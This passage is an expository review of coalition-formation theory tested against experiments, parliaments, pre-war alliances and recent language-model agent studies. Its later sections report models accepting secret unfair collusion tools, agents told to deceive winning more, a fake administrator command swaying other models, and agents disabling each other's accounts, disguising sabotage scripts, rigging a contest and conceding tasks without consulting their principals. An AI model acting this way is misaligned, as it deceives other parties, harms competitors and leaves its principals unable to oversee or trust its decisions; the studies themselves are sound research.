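Paying agents a share of the results does not remove this incentive. Suppose electrician 3 is bad. If 3 admits it, the carpenter would expect at most 350 from working with 3 and would choose electrician 2 instead. If the carpenter believes that 3 is good, the expected earnings from their project are 800. Electrician 3 can then ask for 46% and still leave the carpenter with more than the 430 expected from the project with 2. The project actually has only a 10% chance of success, so 3 can expect just 46, but 3 would have earned nothing by being honest.

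Agents may also lie about whom they want to work with. Suppose buyers F and G each need one of two suppliers, 1 and 2. F prefers 1 and G prefers 2, but supplier 1 prefers G and supplier 2 prefers F. All four would rather have either partner than none. Two matchings are stable. One gives both buyers their first choice, and the other gives both suppliers theirs.

If the platform picks the buyers' favourite, supplier 1 can falsely claim that it would rather have no partner than work with F. The only stable matching under these reports pairs 1 with G and 2 with F, so supplier 1 gets its first choice. If the platform picks the suppliers' favourite, F can gain by making the same false claim about supplier 2. Therefore, no rule that always picks a stable matching can make honesty the best policy for everyone, as Alvin Roth proved in 1982. In Gale and Shapley's procedure, honesty is always best for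 the side that makes the offers, but the side that receives them can sometimes gain by lying.

Honesty can be best for everyone if preferences are more restricted. Suppose all agents put friends first and the platform forms the strongly connected components of the friendships they report. An agent shares a component with a friend exactly when a chain of reported friendships leads from that friend back to the agent. The agent's own report cannot create such a chain, so an honest report already puts it with every friend it could be with. It also cannot get rid of enemies by lying without losing a friend, because any enemies in its component are there through chains that start with one of its friends. José Alcalde and Pablo Revilla proved in 2004 that honesty is also best under a more general version of this rule when agents care first about their favourite subset of a coalition.

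These results assume that the platform knows what kind of preferences its agents have. If an agent must report friends and enemies but its principal cares about something else, the principal may still have a reason to lie.

### How well pairs of AI models share information

Even honest partners with the same goal may earn less than their abilities suggest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured this for 11 models from seven providers on 32 kinds of puzzle, such as mazes, family trees and timetables. They divided the information in each puzzle into two partial views, neither of which was enough to find the answer. Two copies of a model each received one view and could exchange messages up to 50 times. For comparison, a single copy received the whole puzzle and had one chance to revise its answer. Each model attempted each kind of puzzle 50 times in each condition,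 and a program scored the answers from 0 to 1:

| Type of task | One copy, whole puzzle | One copy, both partial views | Two copies, one view each | Average loss in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Relational, such as family trees | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24% |
| Constraints, such as timetables | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 15% |

The last column compares two copies with one copy that had the whole puzzle. The average loss across all tasks was 28%. Most of it came from communication, since one copy given both partial views did almost as well as one given the whole puzzle. In failed conversations, the models often invented facts, did not ask for what they needed, or accepted an answer without checking it. Instructing them to avoid these mistakes recovered about 38% of the loss.

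Weaker models lost about half their score when working in pairs, while GPT-5's average fell only from 0.99 to 0.93. On constraint tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better in pairs. The effect of pairing therefore varies a great deal with the task and the model, but the formula Guo and colleagues use subtracts 0.37 from the value of every pair.

The loss does not mean that either partner would do better by leaving. The single copy had both halves of the information, while an agent that left would have only its own. Judging whether a pair is stable requires knowing how each model scores with only its own half, which Sun and colleagues did not measure. Their comparison is more useful to someone who could give all the information to one model, which principals who want to keep their data private cannot do.

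Sun and colleagues also paired a weak model, GPT-4.1-nano, with each of three stronger ones:

| Stronger model | Two copies of the stronger model | Mixed pair | Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.71–0.76 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.80 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.35 |

They treat the two-copy scores as each model's value alone and conclude that the mixed pairs are worth less than their stronger member. But those scores also come from pairs, so the table shows how much a model's partner matters.

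If earnings were proportional to these scores, equal sharing would again sort the agents by ability. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two of GPT-4.1-nano would earn 1.46 in total as mixed pairs but 1.22 if paired by model. Yet each Claude agent would get 0.43 with the other Claude agent and 0.37 in a mixed pair, so the two would leave their weaker partners unless those partners could pay them to stay.

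## How well do theories predict the coalitions that people form?

Researchers can compare theories of coalition formation with decades of evidence from laboratory experiments, parliaments and wars. A theory may predict the winning coalition's size, its members or how they will share their gains, and it can be right about one and wrong about the others.

### One vote, several forecasts

William Riker's *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) predicts that when the winners take a fixed prize at the losers' expense, people will form coalitions only as large as they think they need to win. Any additional member would take a share of the prize without adding anything. Political scientists call this prediction the size principle.

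William Gamson proposed in 1961 that people expect to share the prize in proportion to the resources they contribute, such as votes. Under this rule, known as Gamson's law, a party gets more when its votes make up a larger part of the coalition's total, so it should prefer the winning coalition with the fewest votes.

David Baron and John Ferejohn's 1989 model starts from the bargaining procedure. Someone chosen at random proposes how to divide the prize, and everyone votes. If a majority accepts, the game ends. Otherwise, the next proposer is also chosen at random.

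Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003), in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, tested these ideas on a game in which three players divide $30. Two of them control 45 votes each and the third controls 9. Any two players have a majority of the 99 votes, so this is the three-agent majority game again and its core is empty. The other theories make these predictions:

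| Theory | Winning coalition | Division of the $30 |
|---|---|---|
| Size principle | 45 and 9 votes | – |
| Gamson's law | 45 and 9 votes | $25 and $5 |
| Baron and Ferejohn | the proposer and either other player | $20 for the proposer, $10 for the partner |
| Shenoy's payment by voting power | any two players | $15 each |

Baron and Ferejohn's prediction depends on what a player can expect after turning down an offer. Before a proposer is picked at random, each player expects $10 on average, so it will accept $10 now. The proposer needs only one other player's support, so it can offer that player $10 and keep $20. The number of votes each player holds does not affect this division, because any two players can win.

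Votes can still affect who receives an offer. Suppose each player's chance of proposing is proportional to its votes. The small player then proposes only one time in 11, but it still gets $10 on average. If it averaged less, it would be the cheaper partner, and both large players would always choose it. For its average to be $10, the large players must choose it 90% of the time: 1/11 × $20 + 10/11 × 0.9 × $10 = $10.

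### What players did

Each player in the experiment entered a proposal, and the computer picked one for a vote. In some groups, all three players had an equal chance of having their proposal picked, and in others the chances were proportional to their votes. Frechette and colleagues held ten elections per session, paid players for one chosen at random, and brought some players back for a second session.

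Among these experienced players, proposers kept 51% of the money on average when the chances were equal and 52% when they were proportional. Baron and Ferejohn's model predicts 67%, while Gamson's law implies averages of 62% and 78%, respectively. With equal chances, players with 45 votes asked for 53% and those with 9 votes for 52%, whereas Gamson's law predicts 83% and 17%.

The model was better at predicting how behaviour would change. When chances were proportional to votes, experienced large players included the small player in 77% of their proposals and the other large player in 47%, with some proposals including both. When chances were equal, large players had no clear preference, as the model predicts.

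Proposers had good reason to ask for less than $20, because players rejected almost every offer below $10, and inexperienced players rejected about a quarter of offers between $10 and $14.49. Frechette and colleagues find that proposers maximised their expected earnings by offering roughly what they did.

The size principle holds here only if size means the number of players needed to win. Among experienced players, 85% of proposals gave money to only two of the three, but players did not consistently choose the coalition with the fewest votes.

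### How the rules of bargaining matter

The review *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020) reports similar results for larger committees. Proposers get more than their partners but less than Baron and Ferejohn's model predicts, even after many rounds. In a five-member committee with majority voting and no loss from delay, the model predicts that the proposer will keep 60%.

Allowing the members to talk brings their behaviour closer to this prediction, although in theory talk should change nothing, because everyone already knows the rules and the payoffs. When Agranov and Tergiman let members of five-person committees exchange messages before each proposal, those hoping to join the coalition competed by naming the smallest share they would accept. Proposers then chose the members who asked for the least and kept more for themselves. When every member had to agree, most messages were public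 and concerned fairness, and the shares became more equal.

Negotiation rules affect how people bargain, but less than the models predict. In one comparison, players either followed Baron and Ferejohn's procedure or took turns demanding shares until a majority's demands could all be met. When one player had three times as many votes as each of the others, the results of the two procedures differed much less than the theory predicts.

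Earlier experiments often let people negotiate freely and tested predictions from cooperative game theory. One such prediction comes from Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler's bargaining set, in which a member's threat to leave does not count if the partner can make an equally good counter-offer. In the running example, the bargaining set predicts that if A and B form a pair, A will get 4.5 and B 3.5. Suppose A threatens to take 5 of the 7 it could earn with C, leaving C with 2. The threat does not count because B can offer C the same 2 and keep 4, which is more than its current 3.5. The bargaining set predicts how a pair will divide its earnings, but not which pair will form. James Kahan and Amnon Rapoport's *Theories of Coalition Formation* (1984) reviews experiments that tested the bargaining set and rival theories with three or more players. No single theory fits all the results.

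### Committees with and without a core

In many votes, a committee chooses one policy for everyone and has no money to divide. A policy is then in the core if no majority prefers another policy to it. Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott tested how well the core predicts what committees choose in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978).

A committee of five people had to choose a point on a grid. Each member had an ideal point and earned more if the committee's choice was close to it. Any member could propose replacing the current point, and a majority vote decided. The meeting ended when a majority voted to adjourn.

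In one arrangement, the ideal points of four members lay at the ends of two lines that crossed at the fifth member's ideal point. That point was the core because moving away from it in any direction would hurt the fifth member and at least one member from each line, so a majority would object. In another arrangement, Fiorina and Plott moved the fifth member's ideal point slightly, which left the core empty.

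When a core existed, it predicted the committees' choices better than any of the 15 or so rival theories, although only 7 of 40 committees in the first arrangement chose exactly the core point. Larger payments brought committees closer to it. When there was no core, the choices still clustered near the centre, even though theorems by Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield show that a suitable series of majority votes can then generally lead from any point to any other.

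A single decision may not reveal instability, because the committee has no chance to change its mind. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) therefore had committees decide repeatedly, using two of Fiorina and Plott's arrangements. The choices drifted away from the core over time, and an empty core had no noticeable effect. A follow-up experiment in Cologne with 48 committees of five also varied how far apart the members' ideal points were. Each committee made 20 decisions on a grid of 200 by 150 units. The table shows how widely its choices were spread around their average:

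| Ideal points | With a core | Without a core |
|---|---|---|
| Close together | 11.7 | 13.9 |
| Far apart | 40.7 | 44.3 |

The spread of decisions was 19% larger without a core when the ideal points were close together and 9% larger when they were far apart, but neither difference was statistically significant. The spread was more than three times as large when the ideal points were far apart as when they were close together. When they were close together, the average distance between one decision and the next was 9.4 units without a core and 6.0 with one, a larger difference than in the spread.

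Committees often chose the core and then left it. When members' ideal points were close together, eight of the twelve committees that had a core chose it at least once, but only one of those eight kept it until the end. Concern for fairness may explain why the others left. Proposals were more likely to pass if they raised the lowest payoff, and committees gradually moved towards the member whose ideal point was farthest from the core.

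These results show only that an empty core makes little difference when a small change in preferences would make the core nonempty. In a game like the division of $30, the number of winners and their approximate shares are predictable, but if all three players have equal votes and equal chances of proposing, no theory discussed here can predict which two will win.

### How a committee can miss the core

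McKelvey and Ordeshook, in *Some Experimental Ambiguities with Respect to the Core for Majority Rule Voting*, found that committees can also miss a core because of how they take their decisions. Five players had to decide which of five bills to pass, and each bill that passed changed their payoffs. Two of the bills affected them as follows:

| Player | Bill A | Bill B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −2 | +8 |
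| 2 | −2 | +10 | +8 |
| 3 | +4 | −8 | −4 |
| 4 | −8 | +4 | −4 |
| 5 | −5 | −5 | −10 |

Players 1 and 2 can trade votes. Bill A then passes with the support of players 1, 2 and 3, and bill B passes with the support of players 1, 2 and 4. But players 3, 4 and 5 are all worse off when both bills pass, so a majority would prefer that neither did.

In 42 games of this kind, committees reached the core only 45% of the time. McKelvey and Ordeshook then changed one version so that committees had to choose among complete packages, listing 26of the 32 possible combinations of bills as single options. All seven committees that played the changed version chose the core.

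In another game, with 14 options, committees chose the core in only 60% of 30 trials. The rate was 75% when players knew only their own preferences and 43% when they knew how everyone ranked the options. When committees did not choose the core, they usually chose the same alternative, which only two options could beat. Both options needed the votes of the same three players, one of whom had little to gain. McKelvey and Ordeshook suggest that a player who could have proposed the core may also have feared that another majority would soon replace it.

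### How parties share cabinet posts

Gamson's law is more accurate in parliaments than in the laboratory. Studies of coalition governments find that, as the law predicts, parties get ministries roughly in proportion to the seats they contribute, without the large bonus that Baron and Ferejohn's model predicts for the prime minister's party.

Frechette and colleagues argue that this evidence is weaker than it looks. Such studies often fit a line to parties' shares of the ministries and their shares of the coalition's seats. If Gamson's law were exactly right, the line would start at 0 and have a slope of 1. Frechette and colleagues simulated 198 elections in which every player followed Baron and Ferejohn's model. The line fitted to the results started at 0.30 and had a slope of 0.40. Votes therefore seemed to increase a player's share, but players with more votes got more only because they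 proposed more often.

This explanation requires larger parties to be more likely to lead the negotiations, and *An Empirical Investigation of Coalition Bargaining Procedures* finds that they are. Data from 11 parliamentary democracies fit a model in which a party's chance of making the first attempt to form a government is proportional to its number of seats. A model in which parties always try in order of size, starting with the largest, fits poorly.

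Data from real governments still fit Gamson's law much better than the simulated data do, with a fitted line that starts close to 0 and has a slope close to 1. Frechette and colleagues suggest that this is partly because larger parties often have more real bargaining power. When there are many parties, extra seats can give a party more ways to form a majority, but they don't for the three players in the experiment. If so, we cannot tell from proportional shares alone whether parties follow a norm of proportionality or bargain according to their power.

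### Which parties govern

Predicting which parties will govern is harder than predicting how they will share the posts. The size principle often fails, because minority governments and governments with more parties than they need are both common in Europe. One reason is that parties care about policy as well as posts. For example, a minority government in the centre can survive if its opponents on the left and right cannot agree on a replacement.

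Seven parties can form 127 different governments, so a random guess has less than a 1% chance of being right, or about 1.6% if only coalitions with a majority can govern. Predicting that the outgoing coalition will return works much better. Martin and Stevenson (2010) report that in their 2001 study of government formation, the outgoing coalition returned immediately about 35% of the time. If a seven-party parliament has a 35% chance of keeping its outgoing coalition and all other governments are equally likely, the outgoing coalition is about 68 times as likely as any other.

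A model should therefore be compared with the rule of always predicting no change, as well as with chance. A model that names the right government in 30% of cases does far better than a random guess but worse than this rule. Forecasting is easier if partly correct predictions count. Martin and Stevenson cite a finding by G. Bingham Powell that governments in a sample of multiparty democracies survived elections unchanged 44% of the time and were completely replaced only 17% of the time, so at least part of the outgoing government stayed in office after 83% of elections.

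The usual statistical approach, which Martin and Stevenson took in 2001, compares the government that formed with all the others that could have formed. It estimates how much a coalition's chances of forming rise with each feature, such as having a majority, including the largest party or having governed before. Such a model can combine several theories, but it may fit chance patterns in the data, so the fairest test is on governments that the researchers did not use to build it.

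Successive governments in a country often involve the same parties, leaders and disagreements, so a hundred governments from ten countries provide less evidence than a hundred unrelated negotiations would. A coalition may also return because the conditions that first brought its members together have persisted, so its return does not by itself show that being in office helped it.

### Alliances before the Second World War

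Robert Axelrod and D. Scott Bennett tried to predict alliances between states in *A Landscape Theory of Aggregation* (1993). Their model divides states into two camps. Each state i has a size sᵢ, and each pair of states has a number pᵢⱼ that is positive if they tend to cooperate and negative if they tend to come into conflict. The energy of an alignment is

E = Σ sᵢsⱼpᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs in opposite camps.

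Energy is low when friends are in the same camp and enemies are in opposite camps. Suppose three states each have size 1. Two are friends (p = 1), and the third is an enemy of both (p = −1 with each). Putting the friends together against their enemy gives an energy of −2. Putting one friend with the enemy gives 1 − 1 = 0, and putting all three in one camp also gives 0.

States move one at a time to the camp that suits them better. Each move lowers the energy, so the moves must end. The same argument proves that a Nash-stable partition exists when values are symmetric, except that here states can choose only between two camps and cannot stay alone.

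Axelrod and Bennett applied the model to 1936 data on 17 European states. They estimated each pair's tendency to cooperate from ethnic conflicts, religion, border disputes, types of government and past wars. Of the 65,536 possible alignments, the one with the lowest energy matched the wartime alliances except for Poland and Portugal. Only 154 alignments have two or fewer states in the wrong camp, so a random guess would do this well about once in 426 attempts.

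But a random guess is a weak baseline, because anyone who knew the main hostilities of 1936 could have placed several states correctly. The score also depends on the date chosen for the comparison, since the Soviet Union had a non-aggression pact with Germany from 1939 until Germany invaded it in 1941. The forecast covers 17 states but only one war, in which each state's choice affected the others.

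Changing a model after seeing its errors can also make it look better than it is. Hatamian, in *On Alliance Prediction by Energy Minimization, Neutrality and Separation of Players*, adds either a neutral camp or the effect of physical distance between states, and either change alone moves Portugal out of the Axis camp. Neutrality is a natural addition because Portugal did stay neutral, but since both changes produce the improvement, it is weak evidence for either one.

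Galam (1998), in *Comment on “A landscape theory of aggregation”*, objects to Axelrod and Bennett's explanation of instability. Many of their conclusions depend on frustration, which occurs when no alignment can satisfy every relationship. For example, three mutual enemies cannot all be in different camps if there are only two. Galam argues that the model Axelrod and Bennett derived from their data contains no frustration, so those conclusions do not follow from it.

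In *Response to Galam's Comment* (1998), Axelrod and Bennett defend the model's record, citing its prediction for the 17 European states and its success with later alliances. The later cases help answer the concern about relying on one war, but they don't settle the dispute about frustration, because the model can predict the right alliances even if Axelrod and Bennett are wrong about what makes alliances unstable.

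## Which coalitions do AI agents form in experiments?

AI agents learned to form teams before language models could negotiate. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Yoram Bachrach and colleagues trained agents by trial and error to propose teams and divide the proceeds. The agents beat hand-written negotiating programs, and their shares roughly matched those defined as fair in cooperative game theory. Alliances were harder to form in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020), by Edward Hughes and colleagues. Agents with ordinary training failed to form them because each ally could gain by betraying the other, but agents succeeded once they could make contracts that the game enforced.

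Agents built on language models can negotiate from written instructions without special training. Few experiments record which coalition these agents form and compare it with a theoretical prediction. Most measure something narrower, such as whether agents say they want to stay in a group, which offers pass a vote, or whether allies keep their promises.

### Do agents say they want to stay?

The experiment by Guo and colleagues is the closest to the theory of hedonic games. Six agents, two each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, formed groups to answer questions that needed mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each round, every agent saw the current partition and said whether it wanted to stay or move, and one agent could then move. An episode ended when nobody wanted to move, or after 30 rounds. Guo and colleagues ran 400 episodes with each of six methods:

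| How agents chose their groups | Episodes reported as Nash-stable | Same answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 28.3% | – |
| Greedily, by largest immediate share | 52.1% | 71% |
| Plain question | 41.8% | 64% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 74% |
| Several lines of reasoning, majority answer | 62.7% | 79% |
| Structured prompt | 73.2% | 86% |

The structured prompt told each agent to consider each group's skills, how well those skills complemented one another, the likely results, the coordination overhead and its own expected share.

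These rates cannot describe the game that Guo and colleagues define. In that game, members share equally the average of their group's best scores on the three skills, minus the cost of coordination. The stronger GPT-4 agent scores 0.68, 0.73 and 0.76, an average of 0.72. A lone agent's cost is 0.15, so it earns 0.57 alone. Its best partner is a Claude agent that scores 0.81 on factual knowledge. That raises the average to 0.75, but coordination now costs 0.37, and each partner gets only 0.19. The same calculation for other groups gives these results:

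| Group | Value | Each member's share |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest agent alone | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Weakest agent alone | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Best pair | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Best group of three | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Best group of four | −0.15 | −0.04 |

Every agent does best alone, whatever the others do, so the partition with all six agents alone is the only Nash-stable one. It is also the only core-stable one and has the highest total value.

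Three of the reported results are incompatible with the only stable partition being the one where every agent is alone. Six agents can be partitioned in 203 ways, so choosing at random would produce the stable partition about 0.5% of the time, not 28.3%. Greedy agents would all leave their groups and end up alone, so they should reach stability every time. And if 73.2% of the episodes with the structured prompt had ended with six separate agents, the average number of groups would have been more than 4.6, not the 2.8 that Guo and colleagues report.

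The discrepancy comes from how they checked stability. They asked each agent three times whether it would prefer any of the other groups and took the majority answer, rather than comparing payoffs. The prompt gave agents the skill scores but left them to estimate the cost of coordination. In one episode that counted as stable, a lone GPT-4 agent joined two others because its mathematics would complement their factual knowledge. According to the formula, this move reduced its payoff from 0.57 to 0.04.

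The 73.2% is therefore the share of episodes in which all the agents said they were content. This share still matters because an agent that changes its answer each time someone asks will not settle in any coalition. Across the five methods with data on both consistency and contentment, agents that answered more consistently were also content more often. When Guo and colleagues increased the randomness of the models' answers, the rate with the structured prompt fell to 41.5%. The rate with the structured prompt was 82.3% for four agents and 57.2% for ten. Groups of only Claude agents reached 81.2%, and groups of only Llama agents reached 62.3%.

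But an agent that is content in a group where it receives a payoff of 0.04 serves its principal badly. Equal sharing guarantees a core-stable partition, and the one in this game was easy to find, so any failure to reach it was due to the agents' judgement. All the models date from 2024, and newer ones might estimate the costs better, especially if the prompt stated them.

### When two can outvote the third

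Voting avoids the problem of declared preferences because a vote has consequences that everyone can check. In the experiments in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), three copies of a model each represented a different group, with instructions to get the best payoff for it. One copy chose a plan from a menu as the final offer, and all three voted on it. If the offer failed, every group received a fallback payoff.

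GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted and exactly one of the eight plans would benefit all three. Each game led to two votes under majority rule and two under unanimity. For one vote under each rule, the representatives had seen only which plans the others proposed. For the other, they had also read the accompanying messages.

| Rule | Votes held | Plans passed | Plans that left a group worse off |
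|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 24 | 15 | 15 |
| Unanimity | 24 | 2 | 0 |

Under majority rule, every successful coalition consisted of two representatives who gained at the third's expense. People who divide money by majority vote also tend to leave someone out. In six other games, one plan was clearly best for everyone, and it passed every time under both rules. The representatives could therefore use the voting procedure when their interests agreed.

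Requiring unanimity protected the third group but rarely led to a deal, even though each menu contained a plan that all three should have accepted. The two representatives who did not control the final offer could make counteroffers, but under this rule they never suggested that plan.

Ali then looked more closely at why good plans did not reach a vote. This time the model was Qwen3-Next-80B, the menu had four plans and the rule was always unanimity. The representative whose group stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan could first ask for a different one. One game had these payoffs:

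| Plan | Proposer | Representative making the request | Third representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| The plan offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The proposer offered the plan that would give it 77 points. This would have made sense under majority rule, but the vote had to be unanimous, so the plan had no chance. The representative who would have received 33 voted no, and all three groups got the fallback. The proposer could have had 57 from the other compromise, which the others had reason to accept, so asking for too much lost its group 16 points.

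In all 60 games of this kind, the representative at risk asked for a plan that benefited everyone. The proposer saw this request and a reminder that the offer needed three votes, but only six games ended in an agreement that benefited all three. When a second copy of the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31.

That is a large improvement, but from a very low base. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a proposer that picked at random would have offered one of them in about 30 of the 60 games, and one that always granted the request would have done so in every game. With the counts, the model did about as well as the random proposer. It also did not need to work out how anyone would vote, because it could choose a plan marked with a three.

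The voters made no such mistakes. Across both versions, they approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the representative at risk rejected all 83 that would have harmed its group. The models could judge an offer but could not predict how another copy of the same model would judge it. That prediction requires only one step of foresight, much less than farsighted stability assumes. These counts come from Ali's tests of one model, with known payoffs and a single final offer. A proposer that could try again after a rejection might learn to ask for less.

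### Choosing a partner from another model family

Unlike the two experiments above, *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) provides some evidence about which partners agents prefer when the candidates are different models. Zeng and Rudzicz offered an agent in a four-player game a secret advantage that it could use only with a partner. The advantage was either a private message channel or a set of strategic hints. In the standard offer, they told the agent that this advantage was unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the alliance formed only if the partner also agreed.

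Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of the standard offers. Four of the twelve were commercial models or models that the researchers reached through a provider, and their choices for the strategic hints were as follows:

| Model that received the offer | Offers accepted | Most common choice of partner | Offers that led to an alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (97%) | 3% |
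| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (95%) | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | GPT-4.1 (99%) | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | – | 0% |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always invited the one model that refused every invitation. Zeng and Rudzicz shuffled the list of candidates for each invitation, so a candidate's position cannot explain such strong preferences. The preferences were weaker in the private channel, where GPT-4.1's invitations led to an alliance 30% of the time.

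The procedure ended after one refusal, so the experiment does not show which alliances would have formed if agents could try again. That depends on their second choices. If GPT-4.1's second choice were Gemini, the two would form a stable pair, because Gemini would have its first choice and Claude would still refuse GPT-4.1. But if GPT-4.1's second choice were DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek-R1 preferred Gemini to GPT-4.1, the three willing models would have the same circular preferences as the three roommates, and no pair would be stable.

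The wording of the offer also affected whether models accepted it. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, without mentioning unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the private channel every time and the hints about half the time. Qwen2.5-72B, the only other model that had refused the standard offers, accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Some newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. A model's refusal to join a coalition may therefore depend on how the coalition is described, even when its members and their gains stay the same.

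The agent's instructions had a similar effect on some models. The standard prompt told agents to maximise their survival and points. Without that sentence, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14% of the time instead of 100%, but it still always accepted the private channel. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24% for the hints and 68% for the channel. Gemini accepted almost every offer with the instruction and every offer without it.

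In separate games between small open-weight models, agents that formed an alliance coordinated against the other players and kept a lead over them. The excluded players did not know the alliance existed, so they could not try to win over one of its members, as an excluded agent would in the theory.

### Alliances that nobody enforces

Alliances can also change during a game. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four players fight over a map of 12 territories. Each player had a secret goal of controlling two regions, and the first to reach its goal won. On each turn, a player could hold one private conversation with an opponent and place some of its troops on an opponent's territory as support. Nothing enforced agreements, and since only one player could win, no alliance could last.

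O'Neill and colleagues ran 1,136 games in total. In 82 of them, one of 40 people from their university played against three AI agents. They repeated these games from the same starting positions with an AI agent in the person's place, once with agents drawn from six models and once with Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest of the six:

| | People | Average AI agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
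| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations with deception | unknown | 20.2% | 31.2% |
| Opponents approached per game | 1.94 | 1.60 | 1.88 |

(In one passage, O'Neill and colleagues put the share of people's negotiations that ended in a deal at 83.5%, but their introduction and their full results both have 73.5%.)

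People were harder to make a deal with and gave away much less. They also negotiated with more opponents than the average agent, and were more willing to attack the opponents they negotiated with. People were significantly less reliable partners than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only comparison in which the data support such a difference. O'Neill and colleagues make the same claim about AI agents in general, but the difference between people and the average agent, 65.4% against 70.2%, could easily be due to chance. We can't tell whether people or AI agents deceived more, because another model identified deception by reading the agents' private reasoning, and there was no such record for people.

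A further set of games, with 162 starting positions, tested changes to one agent while its opponents stayed the same:

| Change to the agent | Games won | Agreements kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 70.6% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% | – |
| Told to keep one partner throughout | 16.7% | 77.0% |
| Told to propose deals in its own favour | 30.9% | 63.9% |
| Told to seek troops from opponents | 30.9% | 69.6% |
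| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 62.2% |

An agent that could not negotiate, and so was left out of every alliance, won about half as often as the unchanged agent. An agent told to keep one partner deceived its opponents less and kept more of its agreements. It also won less often, although that difference may be due to chance. The agent told to deceive did so in 83% of its negotiations and won one and a half times as many games as the unchanged agent.

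That advantage depends on opponents continuing to make deals. If all four players received the same instruction, they could not all win more often, because each game has only one winner. They might also stop believing one another, which would make alliances harder to form. O'Neill and colleagues did not test this case. They report how often players approached different opponents, but not whether the players with the most compatible goals became allies.

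Diplomacy is a more complex board game of the same kind, in which seven European powers negotiate and then all move at once. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had language models play it and rate every other power from −2 (enemy) to +2 (ally) after each round of talks. Powers usually become less popular as their armies grow, but OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with the others even when it was strong.

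When o3 and Kimi K2 each played 20 games as France against six copies of a smaller model, their scores were nearly equal. When Duffy and colleagues repeated the comparison without any negotiation, o3 did clearly better. They suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies, which may have held it back when negotiation was allowed. This does not contradict the finding that an agent in the conquest game did worse without negotiation, because its three opponents could still make deals with one another, whereas here nobody could.

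Duffy and colleagues also tested how easily an isolated player could win over the others. They set up a position in which all six other powers saw Turkey as an enemy, and gave Turkey one round of talks to improve its relations. Each approach had 20 trials with each of several models as Turkey:

- Lies and sincere apologies often persuaded at least one power to stop regarding Turkey as an enemy.
- Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy rarely did.
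- A fake administrator's command, telling the recipient to obey, worked about as often as the best of the other approaches, and shifted relations more than twice as far.

In coalition games, an excluded agent usually wins partners by offering them something. Here a false command won partners without improving anyone's prospects in the game. But all six powers were copies of Mistral Small with no instructions about such commands, and larger models may be harder to fool. The test also recorded only how the powers described their relations with Turkey, and a power that calls Turkey a friend may still attack it on the next move.

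### Agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that discovered a conflict while doing ordinary work, unlike agents in a board game, who know from the start that they are competing. Three copies of a Claude model each had to translate the same Python program into a different language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic watched each group for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

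All the models soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly searched for and shut down the others' programs, sometimes disguising these scripts as another agent's work. Anthropic sorted the results into four groups:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one gave up.
- **Truce:** all three agreed on a way to end the conflict.
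- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on after four hours.

How the episodes ended depended heavily on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or not at all. More capable agents were not always more peaceful, though. In some episodes, agents based on Mythos models locked out the others before restoring their access and negotiating.

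In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide. In several episodes with Mythos 5, they settled the matter themselves with a contest between the three versions of the program. The agent using the language Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. The other two accepted the result and gave up their tasks.

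The grand coalition of agents reached this agreement, but two of the three principals did not get the program they had asked for, and their agents had conceded without consulting them. A coalition of agents can thus be stable because its members are willing to compromise on their principals' behalf, and it may break up when the principals find out. When the agents stopped and asked a person, the principals could still bargain for themselves.

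The experiment provides little evidence about which coalitions form, because the three tasks gave two agents almost nothing to gain by joining forces against the third. Each agent had a different target language, and the program could end up in only one. If two agents had shared a target language, or could have divided the program between them, the experiment could have shown whether they formed a pair.

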